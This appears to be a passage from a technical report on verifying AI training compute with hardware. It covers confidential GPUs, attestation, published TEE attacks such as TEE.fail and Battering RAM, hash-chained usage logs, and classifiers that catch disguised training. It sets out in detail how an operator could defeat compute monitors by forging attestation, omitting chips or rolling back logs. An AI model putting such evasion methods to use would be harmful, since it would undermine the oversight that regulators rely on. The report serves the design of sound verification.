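A partition on the host processor is of limited use if the accelerator is outside the protected area. GPU confidential computing extends a confidential VM to include GPUs. Nvidia's documents show that GPU confidential computing already supported jobs that use several GPUs by April 2026. Ansari wrote that month that it did not yet do so, relying on an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues.

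| GPUs | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Inside the protected area, according to Nvidia |

On Hopper, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential VM. Nvidia's release notes of August 2025 list it as supported, though only on one type of air-cooled server. The mode encrypts data sent between the host and the GPUs but not data sent between GPUs over NVLink, so an operator with physical access might be able to read the NVLink traffic by probing the links.

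Support for Blackwell took longer. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode for up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink, but Nvidia's release notes from that month still listed a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use. A user in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirms having eight-GPU B200 systems working with a later driver.

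Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack from the company's newest generation, as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. These are the manufacturer's descriptions, not the results of independent tests.

The speed penalty seems small. Nvidia measured up to 98 per cent of normal speed when running AI models on Blackwell GPUs with the protection on. The penalty is larger for jobs that launch many small batches of work, because each launch must be encrypted. The measurements do not cover training.

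Ansari argued from the lack of multi-GPU support that TEEs suit small checks better than full frontier training runs. This argument is still somewhat persuasive, because a training run on 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 protected groups of eight, or 139 racks of 72. The verifier would have to collect reports from all of them and find out whether the data passing between groups was protected.

Communication between the groups can also be slow. Large clusters often use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network adapter read and write a GPU's memory without going through the host. Nvidia's release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. Data leaving a protected server would therefore have to pass through the host's memory, which would probably slow a large training run considerably.

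### Whom confidential computing protects

Confidential computing normally protects a customer from the owner of the machine. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties, none of them a regulator, who may distrust each other: the owner of a model, the company that runs the hardware, and the people whose data the model processes. When an AI company trains a model in its own data centre, it is both the customer and the owner of the machine, so the usual protection hides its work from everyone else, including the regulator.

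A newer arrangement, confidential bare metal, gives the customer even more control by letting it run its software directly on the machine, without the infrastructure provider's hypervisor. Nvidia says AI labs can then "operate and verify the environment themselves". Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, reports that Nvidia extended this option to existing Grace Blackwell systems on 21 October 2026, and that customers have to build and secure the whole software stack. For a regulator, this means the AI company would write all the software that sets the partitions.

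A verifier can still use the same tools if it has a say in what software runs. The operator and the verifier could agree on a virtual machine (VM) that contains both the workload and the monitor, and attestation could show that the operator started this VM without changes. The operating system inside the VM would then separate the monitor from the workload. Alternatively, the monitor could run in its own confidential VM on the host and attest to the verifier separately.

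Neither arrangement forces the operator to keep the monitor running. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial of service from the attacks that Nvidia's confidential mode is meant to stop, since a hostile hypervisor can always cut off a virtual machine's network or a GPU's power. A partial remedy is to withhold something the workload needs. In the design Nvidia describes, a key service releases the key to an encrypted model only after the machine passes attestation. A developer that lets another company run its model could require the attested machine to include the monitor, so that the company could not start the model without it. This would not help a regulator impose the monitor on a developer that trains its own model, because that developer already has the model unencrypted.

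Confidential mode also makes the workload harder to measure. Performance counters can reveal what a GPU is doing, so Nvidia disables them when the protection is fully on. Developer mode turns them back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a verifier cannot have both readable counters and a valid attestation. The server's separate management processor cannot replace the counters, because in confidential mode it receives only basic information about the GPU's health. A monitor inside the confidential VM could still log the commands sent to the GPU, and Nvidia could write firmware that counts operations and signs the total.

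### Combining it with MIG

Ideally, a monitor in a GPU instance would also have confidential computing, so that attestation could cover the monitor and the operator could not read its memory. Nvidia had not yet released the driver for this combination when Gu and colleagues tested the H100.

Nvidia's current documents still do not describe a way to use MIG with confidential computing. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe only modes that assign whole GPUs to a confidential VM, with no GPU shared between VMs. Neither their paper nor the August 2025 release notes mention MIG. The release notes list MPS, which shares a GPU through software, as unsupported but possible in a future release.

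In another thread on Nvidia's forum, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user points out that Nvidia's first white paper showed several customers sharing one GPU under confidential computing, but the newer one does not. A second user suggests that the hardware may support such sharing through MIG but has not tried it. No one in the thread explains how to set it up or reports having done so.

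For now, a safety monitor that needs both an accelerator and confidential computing would have to use a whole GPU. According to Nvidia's release notes, one Hopper server can run several confidential virtual machines (VMs), each with a single GPU. Giving the monitor one of the eight GPUs would use 12.5 per cent of the server's GPU capacity, slightly less than reserving a one-seventh MIG slice on every GPU. However, the other seven GPUs would each be in a separate VM and could not exchange data directly, because Hopper's multi-GPU mode requires all eight to be in the same VM.

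Blackwell may be more flexible. Super Protocol lists protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. If one server can run groups of different sizes side by side, a monitor with one GPU would leave the workload seven, split into groups of four, two and one. But for confidential containers, which package programs in lightweight virtual machines, Nvidia requires all the GPUs on a server to go to one virtual machine. A monitor in that set-up would have to share that virtual machine with the workload.

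## What follows from sharing one piece of silicon

A verifier who accepts an attestation report relies on a key inside the chip and on the firmware that uses it. An AI company that runs its own data centre owns that chip. If the company can copy the key or replace the firmware, it can produce a valid report about a partition that does not exist. This is the main objection to monitoring a workload from the same chip. The circuits that separate the monitor from the workload are part of the chip being monitored, so one failure could remove the partition, the monitor and the evidence about both.

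### What the monitor and the workload have in common

Two programs on one chip share several things, and different adversaries can reach each of them.

| What they share | Who can reach it | What a failure can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Power and clock | The owner; sometimes an administrator, through software controls | Any calculation on the chip, including the monitor's |
| Reset | An administrator | The partition and the monitor stop, but the root keys stay secret |
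| Microcode and firmware | An administrator who finds a flaw in how the chip checks updates | The partition, the monitor and attestation together |
| Root keys | An administrator who finds a firmware flaw, or an owner with a laboratory | Attestation; the partition may still work |
| External memory | The owner; sometimes the workload, by disturbing neighbouring memory cells | The monitor's data and keys, and attestation if its keys pass through that memory |

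Microcode is vendor software inside a processor core that determines how the core carries out some instructions. Whoever controls it can control every program on the core and defeat the checks that keep programs apart. A single flaw in microcode could therefore let an attacker undermine everything a verifier relies on without opening the server.

Losing a root key does less damage to the machine itself. The cache masks or GPU instances still work, and the workload still cannot reach the monitor. But the verifier can no longer distinguish this machine from one that has no monitor. A developer watching its own model could accept this, but a regulator could not.

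Faults in power or timing are harder to classify because they can affect any circuit. Wang and Oswald note that attacks on GPUs often cause faults by misusing controls that software can reach, such as those for voltage and clock speed. AI workloads tolerate random faults well, though a precisely placed one can still do harm. An operator who runs a chip slightly outside its safe limits may therefore barely affect a training job, but one wrong bit could corrupt the monitor's count. A wrong bit in a signature can be worse, because with some common signature methods an attacker can calculate the signing key from a faulty signature.

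Physical possession lets the owner work on the power supply and the memory wiring for as long as it likes.

### Flaws that software can exploit

Foreshadow, a transient-execution attack from 2018, broke Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX is an older kind of TEE that protects part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attack exposed all of an enclave's memory and the processor's attestation key. The following year, Plundervolt showed that an administrator could use software to change the processor's voltage, cause errors in SGX's calculations, and recover cryptographic keys from those errors. Neither attack needed any equipment. Intel released updates for both, and the Plundervolt update let machine owners disable the voltage control.

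In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that AMD processors did not properly check the signatures on microcode updates. An administrator could load microcode that AMD had not written, even on a machine running confidential VMs under SEV-SNP. Google demonstrated this with microcode that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. A monitor that took its random numbers from that instruction could expose its signing key, as with CrossTalk. AMD released a fix, and customers can check a machine's attestation report to see whether the fix is installed.

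That check depends on how SEV-SNP makes its signing keys. Each chip contains a secret number called the root seed, and each firmware release has a security version number from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip derives a separate secret for each version:

$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Here *H* is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. When the chip starts, it gives the firmware only the secret for that firmware's own version. Suppose version 10 has a flaw and version 20 fixes it. An attacker who takes over version 10 gets *s*₁₀ and can calculate *s*₉ from it, but not *s*₂₀. The attacker therefore cannot sign a report as version 20. However, anyone who has the root seed can calculate every secret in the chain.

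In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used a software-only attack to extract the root seed from an AMD EPYC Milan chip, which belongs to the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to reinstall old firmware, and an operator has both. With the seed, Shen and Qin could forge valid reports for any firmware version. An operator with Milan servers could therefore leave the 2025 microcode flaw unpatched and send the verifier a report stating that it was fixed.

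Shen and Qin reported the two stages of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026. AMD acknowledged the first and published a security brief about it. The result covers one chip generation, and they do not claim that the attack works on later ones. But the Milan flaw stayed hidden for about five years, and a monitoring scheme might have to rely on a chip for years after it leaves the factory.

A program on a GPU can sometimes change stored bits that it has no permission to write, by disturbing nearby memory cells. Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack called GPUHammer. Flipping one bit cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from about 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A workload that could do this to a monitor might change its log or stop its detection model from working. The attack worked on a workstation GPU, the RTX A6000, but the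 researchers could not flip bits on an A100. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. MIG should also help, because each GPU instance has its own memory channels, so a workload would mostly disturb its own data.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A server's TEE encrypts memory, so data on the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the memory modules, should be unreadable. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that each involved opening the server and fitting an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory.

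| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

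Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a set-up that can observe the memory bus. They built theirs at low cost from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same.

WireTap and TEE.fail only read data, but they threaten more than confidentiality because the data included attestation keys, which an attacker can use to sign false reports. Battering RAM also lets the attacker change protected memory. Intel describes the result on SGX as arbitrary read and write access. An owner with that access to a monitor could alter the log before the monitor signed it, and so would not need to steal its key.

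Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to stop such attacks. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) for WireTap or Battering RAM. When the TEE.fail attack appeared four weeks later, Intel kept the same position in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan to provide mitigations.

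A fix would be difficult. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said a microcode update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory. The older form of SGX, on desktop and laptop processors, had stronger encryption that also detected altered or replayed data, but it could protect only 512 MB. On servers, Intel gave up those protections to cover up to 1 TB. Its two latest Xeon generations have an optional integrity mode that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel does not offer it as a defence against WireTap or TEE.fail.

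### What TEE.fail means for Nvidia's attestation

TEE.fail also affects the accelerator, even though Chuang and colleagues did not have to break a GPU. They presented an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own and passed Nvidia's confidential-computing checks while running GPU workloads without any TEE protection.

Nvidia uses an encrypted session between the GPU and the driver in the host's confidential VM to guard against reports borrowed from a GPU that isn't running the workload. The verifier learns about that driver from the host processor's report. An owner with an Intel attestation key can forge that report, so the verifier can no longer tell whether the GPU is connected to the workload. The owner could then keep one properly configured server to supply GPU reports while training on machines that have no monitor.

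A data-centre accelerator's own memory is harder to tap, because it sits inside the chip's package and has no socket for an interposer. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that attackers might still take such packages apart and reassemble them. That would require much more skill than fitting an interposer. But as long as a GPU's report depends on the host processor's, the owner can attack the host instead, which is easier.

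The monitor's own keys are exposed too. On an AMD server with the newest protections, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential VM. The timing of OpenSSL's signing code does not depend on the key, which helps against a spying workload but not against an owner who can observe the memory bus. A monitor that makes a new signing key at each start and keeps it in protected memory can reveal a restart, but for the same reason it cannot keep the key from the owner.

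The attack also takes little time. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer whose company builds on TEEs, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap. Each Intel processor's report includes an identifier for that processor, so a careful verifier would notice if every report from a data centre carried the same one. To avoid this, the owner would have to extract a key from every server. At 15 minutes each, one set of equipment could attack the 1,250 eight-GPU servers of a 10,000-GPU cluster in 13 days of continuous work. Opening and restarting the servers would take more time, but the total would still be short compared with a training run that lasts months.

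### Why the root of trust can still be on the chip

Phones and payment cards also store secrets on the chip that does the processing. Since 2004, many phones have used Arm's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a secure world and a normal one. Designers commonly assume that an attacker may control the phone's entire ordinary operating system, and the secure world is meant to protect its secrets even then. Payment cards are an even closer parallel, because the bank's secret is on a card held by a customer who could profit from copying it. Banks issue billions of these cards and accept the remaining risk.

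On-chip security can also come from a separate security processor, without partitioning the workload's own cache or cores. Many processors contain one. AMD's is a small Arm core on the same piece of silicon as the main cores. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), this core starts before the main ones and runs its own firmware. It creates the encryption keys for confidential VMs and signs the attestation reports. The hypervisor can send it requests but cannot read its internal state, whatever privileges the hypervisor has on the main cores.

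OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for this kind of root of trust. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together, is a block that a chipmaker can build into a larger data-centre chip. It has its own processor core, memory and cryptographic circuits, so a workload elsewhere on the chip cannot evict its cache lines or mistrain its branch predictor. This avoids most of the leaks that affect cache and core partitions. The block still shares the chip's package and power supply, and the same company makes the block and the rest of the chip.

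Zhou and colleagues also argue that the parts of a core that make it fast are now too complex for anyone to reason reliably about isolation inside the core. The hardware that enforces a boundary between cores does not have to be fast, so it can be simple enough for people to check, as with their filter registers, which lock until a reset. If they are right, the long list of broken TEEs is mostly evidence of the danger of sharing a core with an attacker, and weaker evidence about sharing a chip.

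TEE.fail offers some support for separate security processors. On Intel servers, an enclave on the main cores handles the attestation key, so the key passes through external memory, where Chuang and colleagues extracted it. On AMD servers, the security processor signs the attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues took keys from a program in a confidential VM on these servers, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

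Shen and Qin got that key's root seed on Milan by attacking the security processor's firmware. A separate core therefore doesn't guarantee security, because its software can have bugs too. Zhou and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that AMD's security firmware had a history of serious vulnerabilities. Shen and Qin call the security processor a black box because AMD does not publish how it protects the seed. They found that AMD had protected critical fuses (tiny one-time switches that store permanent data) against reading but not properly against writing. Outside reviewers might have caught that mistake in an open design like OpenTitan. It was a flaw in one product that chipmakers can avoid in later ones.

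Designers of governance hardware also have to decide how much to concentrate security functions in one place. Ansari compares scattering thousands of tiny security blocks across an accelerator with using a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, perhaps based on OpenTitan or Caliptra. The single processor is easier to protect than the scattered blocks, which are each physically exposed, but it lacks their redundancy and is a single point of failure.

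The objection is therefore too strong when applied to software attacks. A chip can contain a monitor that its workload, and even an administrator, cannot corrupt, if the monitor has its own core and memory and its firmware is sound. Commercial products have not reliably met the firmware condition. A cache or core partition adds no protection against physical attack, but that is no reason to expect it to fail against a workload that can only run code.

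### When the owner is the suspect

The comparison with payment cards has limits. A card does a few small calculations for each purchase, and its whole chip can be designed for security. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper protection is on low-power devices such as smart cards, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, runs at billions of cycles per second and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. The stakes also differ, because a thief who copies a card can steal from one account until the bank blocks it, whereas a state that secretly breaks an AI treaty might gain a military advantage that no later penalty could undo.

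Makers of server TEEs do not claim to protect against the server's owner. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. Asad and colleagues explain that the company running the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware, and that SEV-SNP's threat model assumes this company may attack through the hypervisor but will not attack the silicon.

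For a cloud customer, this is a sensible compromise. Large cloud companies have armed guards and a reputation to lose, and they gain little by stealing one customer's data. The exclusion protects against a rogue administrator or a hacked hypervisor, which are the likelier dangers. For a regulator, however, the company in the building is the suspect. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that chip security in general has mostly aimed to protect users' secrets, while monitoring AI chips means that "the users themselves could be attackers".

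Vendors have narrowed the exclusion a little. In 2024, researchers at KU Leuven and their partners published BadRAM, an attack in which memory modules gave the processor false information about where their contents were stored. AMD's firmware now checks for this when a server starts and records the result in the attestation report. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM works despite the fixes Intel and AMD made after BadRAM, because the weakness is in the hardware.

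Some blockchain networks have already tried to use TEEs to protect against the owners of the machines. They let anyone with a valid attestation report join, so the owners had the servers at home. Chuang and colleagues defeated the protections of several such systems. The networks have since begun to check whether a server is in a secure cloud data centre, and some are drawing up lists of individual processors whose location they trust.

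Intel has proposed a standard way to do this, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls it the most important near-term development, though the tools for it had not yet been released when the essay appeared. The endorsement could help a regulator when an AI company rents its chips from a cloud provider that the regulator trusts, but if the AI company owns the data centre, the signature would only confirm that the company being regulated has the chip.

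It is less clear whether the owner would be caught than whether it could succeed. KU Leuven says that someone with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The essay on permissionless TEEs calls interposer attacks "loud", because somebody has to get the equipment past the guards, fit it and retrieve the data, and anyone involved could talk. Both can be right. Guards would not stop a company that employs them, but the company would need many technicians to falsify reports from 1,250 servers, and one of them might go to the regulator. A state could do the work at a military site, with people who face prison for talking.

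O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale with three adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the attacker spends little and is very afraid of discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, it spends a great deal but still wants to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial one, it does not care who finds out. Today's TEEs may be good enough for the minimal case, such as a company that would falsify a compute figure in software but would not send staff to tamper with servers. The equipment for tampering costs under $1,000, too little to deter a covert attacker any longer, so a verifier would need a way to detect the tampering. A seal on the accelerator alone would not be enough, since the 2025 attacks went through the host's memory modules.

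A state with a chip laboratory could also try to extract the security processor's keys directly. It is unclear whether this is getting easier. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the microscopes and ion beams used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper, but chips' features are getting smaller and their layers more numerous, which makes a particular circuit harder to find. The same complexity makes it harder for an inspector to spot a secretly added circuit. A treaty partner would therefore have to worry that the chip's maker had hidden a circuit in it or that its owner might extract the keys. An open design like Caliptra lets the partner read the plans, but the partner would still need a way to check that the factory followed them.

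## Counting compute so that others can believe the count

Suppose an accelerator resists tampering by its owner and produces an accurate, signed log for a whole month. To find out how much computing the operator did that month, a verifier has to add up the logs of thousands of such chips. The total is right only if it includes every chip that did any of the work.

### A month on 10,000 accelerators

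An operator trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 accelerators, each of which can do 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large training run spend a lot of time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they average 40 per cent of their top speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the number of operations is

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.04 \times 10^{25}$$

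This is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the developer has the additional duties.

Now suppose the operator leaves one chip in five out of the record. The recorded total is 0.83 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold. All 8,000 logs in the record are accurate and have valid signatures, and the partitions on those chips may have worked perfectly. The total is wrong only because the verifier does not know about the other 2,000 chips, and no partition on the 8,000 recorded chips can reveal them.

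The operator would need to leave out only 355 chips to bring the record just below the threshold. Stopping the log on all 10,000 chips for about 26 hours would have the same effect, but it would leave a gap in every numbered log, whereas a chip that never reports leaves none. O'Gara and colleagues warn of this kind of selective reporting.

### What to count

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
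|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Gives a firm upper limit on the work done | Includes time when the chip was idle |
| Clock cycles | Reflects changes in the chip's clock speed | Includes cycles spent waiting for data |
| Arithmetic operations | Matches the unit in the law | Depends on what the counter treats as one operation |
| Memory traffic | Helps to tell one kind of job from another | Jobs with equal arithmetic can move very different amounts of data |
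| Energy | Every computation uses some | Newer chips use less of it per operation |

Chip-hours are a crude measure, but they are enough to show that most customers stayed below the threshold. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second needs about 2.8 million hours to do 10²⁵ operations, even at full utilization. A customer who rented fewer chip-hours than that cannot have crossed the threshold with 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the safe limit for a customer who uses them is about 1.4 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud providers to keep such a tally for each customer and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

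The operator in the example used 7.2 million chip-hours, but the verifier would also need to know how busy the chips were. If they averaged 38.5 per cent of top speed instead of 40, the run would fall just below the threshold. An estimate based on chip-hours and a guess about utilisation is not precise enough to show which side of the threshold the run falls on.

Counting operations directly avoids the guess but requires defining what counts as one operation. Accelerators usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in one step, which by convention counts as two operations. A counter that treated this step as one operation would halve the count.

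Training software can also make a chip do more arithmetic than the training method requires. In each training step, the model processes some data in a forward pass, then a backward pass calculates how to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that it learns). According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. To save memory, many programs discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the work from three units to four. A run that needs 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations without this repetition would then show 1.07 × 10²⁵ on the chips' counters, and a law that relied on those counters would have to specify which figure applies.

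### The counters that already exist

Intel and Arm both supply monitors along with their cache-partitioning features. The operating system or hypervisor gives each program a monitoring label, which the processor uses to track how much of the shared cache the program occupies and how much data it moves to and from main memory. Arm lets chipmakers choose which of these monitors to build. The software that sets the partitions also assigns the labels and reads the results, so the operator controls the measurement. The monitors cover only the host processor, so they could show that a training job's data loaders were busy but not how much arithmetic the accelerator did.

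Accelerators have more useful counters. Ansari, drawing on a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, writes that the H100 already tracks floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. These counters cover most of what a regulator would want to know about a single chip. The report suggests adapting them for governance and adding logic to enforce a maximum set by a licence.

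A GPU's performance counters are hard for others to trust because the operator controls them. According to Nvidia's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, an administrator decides who may read the counters, and other users have no access by default. For a program in a container, according to Nvidia's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, someone has to enable access on the host or start the container with administrator permissions. These rules protect the counters from an ordinary workload, but they also let the operator shut out a monitor. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), a host with high privileges can also reset, forge or suppress the counters, and the H100 has no built-in way to seal a log. Ansari similarly rates adapted counters as the cheapest form of on-chip metering but the weakest against a hostile operator, because Nvidia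 designed them for debugging.

Reading the detailed counters can also slow a job greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier monitoring system that used Nsight Compute, Nvidia's profiling tool, and give its overhead as 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, which would make a one-hour job take 13 to 54 hours. Their own system causes no measurable slowdown. It takes nine simpler readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is, but none of them is a count of operations.

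Nvidia's confidential mode turns these counters off, so with current products, keeping a workload secret conflicts with counting its compute. This conflict looks avoidable, because a spy needs many readings per second to follow a model's activity, while a regulator needs perhaps one total per hour. Firmware could keep the counters running, hide their live values from everyone and release signed totals every hour. Those totals would still reveal how heavily the operator uses its chips, which some companies might consider a trade secret.

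A chipmaker could instead build a new meter. In the design Ansari describes, security blocks scattered across the chip each hold an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The main drawback is the time this would take. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had it. He suggests using existing counters in the near term where operators cooperate.

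### Turning a reading into a record

O'Gara and colleagues describe a basic scheme in which the chip measures its own activity, ideally inside a TEE, and signs the measurements. A record that could withstand a hostile operator needs about six steps, each of which counters a different attack.

1. Protected firmware reads a running total directly from the hardware. The operator then cannot supply invented readings through the driver or reset the total to zero.
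2. The firmware labels the reading with the chip's identity, the job, the time and a serial number. This prevents the operator from presenting an idle chip's reading as a busy chip's.
3. The firmware includes a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of the previous record in the new one, so that nobody can delete, insert or reorder records unnoticed.
4. The chip signs the record, which keeps the operator from writing a false log on another computer.
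5. The firmware guards against rollback, in which the operator restores an old copy of the monitor's data to erase what happened since.
6. The verifier adds up the records from all the chips, counting each chip and each period once. The sum exposes an operator who has split one large run into several small ones.

The running total needs a unit large enough to keep the counter from overflowing. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 64-bit counter that goes up by one for each operation would return to zero after about five hours. If it counted in millions of operations, it would last more than 500 years.

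The chain of hashes works as follows. If *r*ᵢ is record number *i* and *H* is a hash function, the firmware calculates

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

where the two vertical bars mean joining two pieces of data end to end. If somebody changes record 100, then *h*₁₀₀ changes, and so does every later value. With one record per hour, a month has 720 records, and a verifier who holds a signed copy of *h*₇₂₀ can detect a change to any of them.

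Hashes and signatures alone do not prevent rollback, because the old copy that the operator restores was once genuine. Suppose the operator copies the monitor's stored data at noon, trains a model until six o'clock and then restores the copy. If the data included the running total, the total loses six hours of work, and the operator can claim that the monitor was off. One remedy is a hardware counter that can only go up, which the firmware advances with every record. Another is to send the newest record to the verifier every hour. The verifier would then have the one o'clock record and could ask why it was missing from the log.

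The job label is the weakest part of the record because the operator names the jobs and could give one training run five names. The operator does not choose the key that identifies each chip, so a verifier should trust each chip's total more than the way the log divides that total among jobs.

Counting carefully also protects honest operators. If the host and the accelerator both log the same job, adding the two logs would double its apparent size. But when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the chips actually perform some operations twice, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the repeated operations count.

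### Meters for cloud bills

Cloud customers who pay by use have a similar problem, because the company that bills them also measures their usage. One early remedy put an observer underneath the cloud company's hypervisor, but its trusted computing base was very large and included an entire Linux kernel.

*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) instead puts the meter and the customer's program together in an Intel SGX enclave. The program must be in WebAssembly, a portable code format that confines a program to its own area of memory. Before the program runs, AccTEE inserts code that counts the instructions it executes. AccTEE also tracks memory use and data going in and out. The enclave prevents the machine's owner from altering the count, and WebAssembly's confinement prevents the program from doing so. Both parties can check by attestation that the agreed meter is in use. Accounting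 slowed the test programs by at most 10 per cent.

Goltzsche and colleagues count instructions instead of time partly because the same program takes longer on a slower machine. SGX also lacks a dependable clock. An enclave's request for the time passes through software that the machine's owner controls, so the owner can hold back the answer.

AccTEE meters programs on an ordinary processor, in enclaves with only 93 MB of usable memory, so it could not hold a large AI workload. Its approach might still carry over to accelerators. Multiplying a matrix with *m* rows and *k* columns by one with *k* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*mkn* operations. A monitor in the same confidential VM as the workload could read the matrix sizes from each command and add up the operations. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, for example, takes about 1.1 trillion operations, or roughly a millisecond on an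 H100. This count would be straightforward for standard library routines, whose behaviour is known, but a developer's custom GPU program could do much more arithmetic than its command suggests.

Billing is also easier than governance, because the two parties have opposite interests. A dishonest cloud company overstates usage and a dishonest customer understates it, so each has a reason to check the other. An AI company that trains in its own data centre is both provider and customer, and it gains by understating usage. A billing system doesn't have to find unmetered work either, since the cloud company just isn't paid for it, but a regulator cares about that work most.

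### Checking the count against the model

A verifier can also estimate compute from the model itself. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. If a standard language model has *N* weights and its developer trains it on *D* tokens, the total is therefore roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 115 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as the run on 10,000 accelerators. If the developer declares that model honestly but the log records only 0.83 × 10²⁵ operations, the verifier can tell that about a fifth of the work is missing. A dishonest developer would declare 12 trillion tokens instead, so that the declaration matched the log.

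Somebody therefore has to check how the developer trained the model. O'Gara and colleagues point to training transcripts, an idea Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. In Shavit's design, the chips occasionally log a snapshot of the model's weights during training, and the developer keeps enough information to show how the training led to it. An inspector can then rerun the training between two neighbouring snapshots and check whether the declared data leads from one to the other. If a run has 1,000 snapshots, rerunning five of the intervals takes about half a per cent of the original compute. Rounding errors vary between chips and between runs, so the match will rarely be exact and the inspector has to allow some difference.

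A developer who trained on 15 trillion tokens but reported 12 trillion would have to fake a training transcript that passed these spot checks. But a developer who never discloses a model does not have to produce a transcript for it, so Shavit's design also depends on tracking who owns the chips.

### Telling training from other work

The EU threshold applies to training, but an operation counter also includes inference, which is running a finished model for users. A company with a popular product may do a great deal of inference. To get a training total, the verifier has to know which operations belonged to training.

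Classifiers can do this fairly well when operators cooperate, as in the results Ansari cites, which reached 95 per cent accuracy. Two teams have since tested classifiers against operators who try to mislead them.

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. It correctly identified whether a chip was training a model 98.2 per cent of the time. They then tested it on disguised training jobs, each time using a kind of disguise absent from the classifier's training data. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent. It fell to 92.2 per cent when they included disguises designed by someone who knew how the classifier worked, and accuracy on those disguises alone ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. The classifier did much better when the disguised job used several GPUs, catching at least 99.6 per cent of the activity. This is encouraging because large training runs always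 use many GPUs, although the tests used no more than eight. All these results assume that the operator cannot forge the readings.

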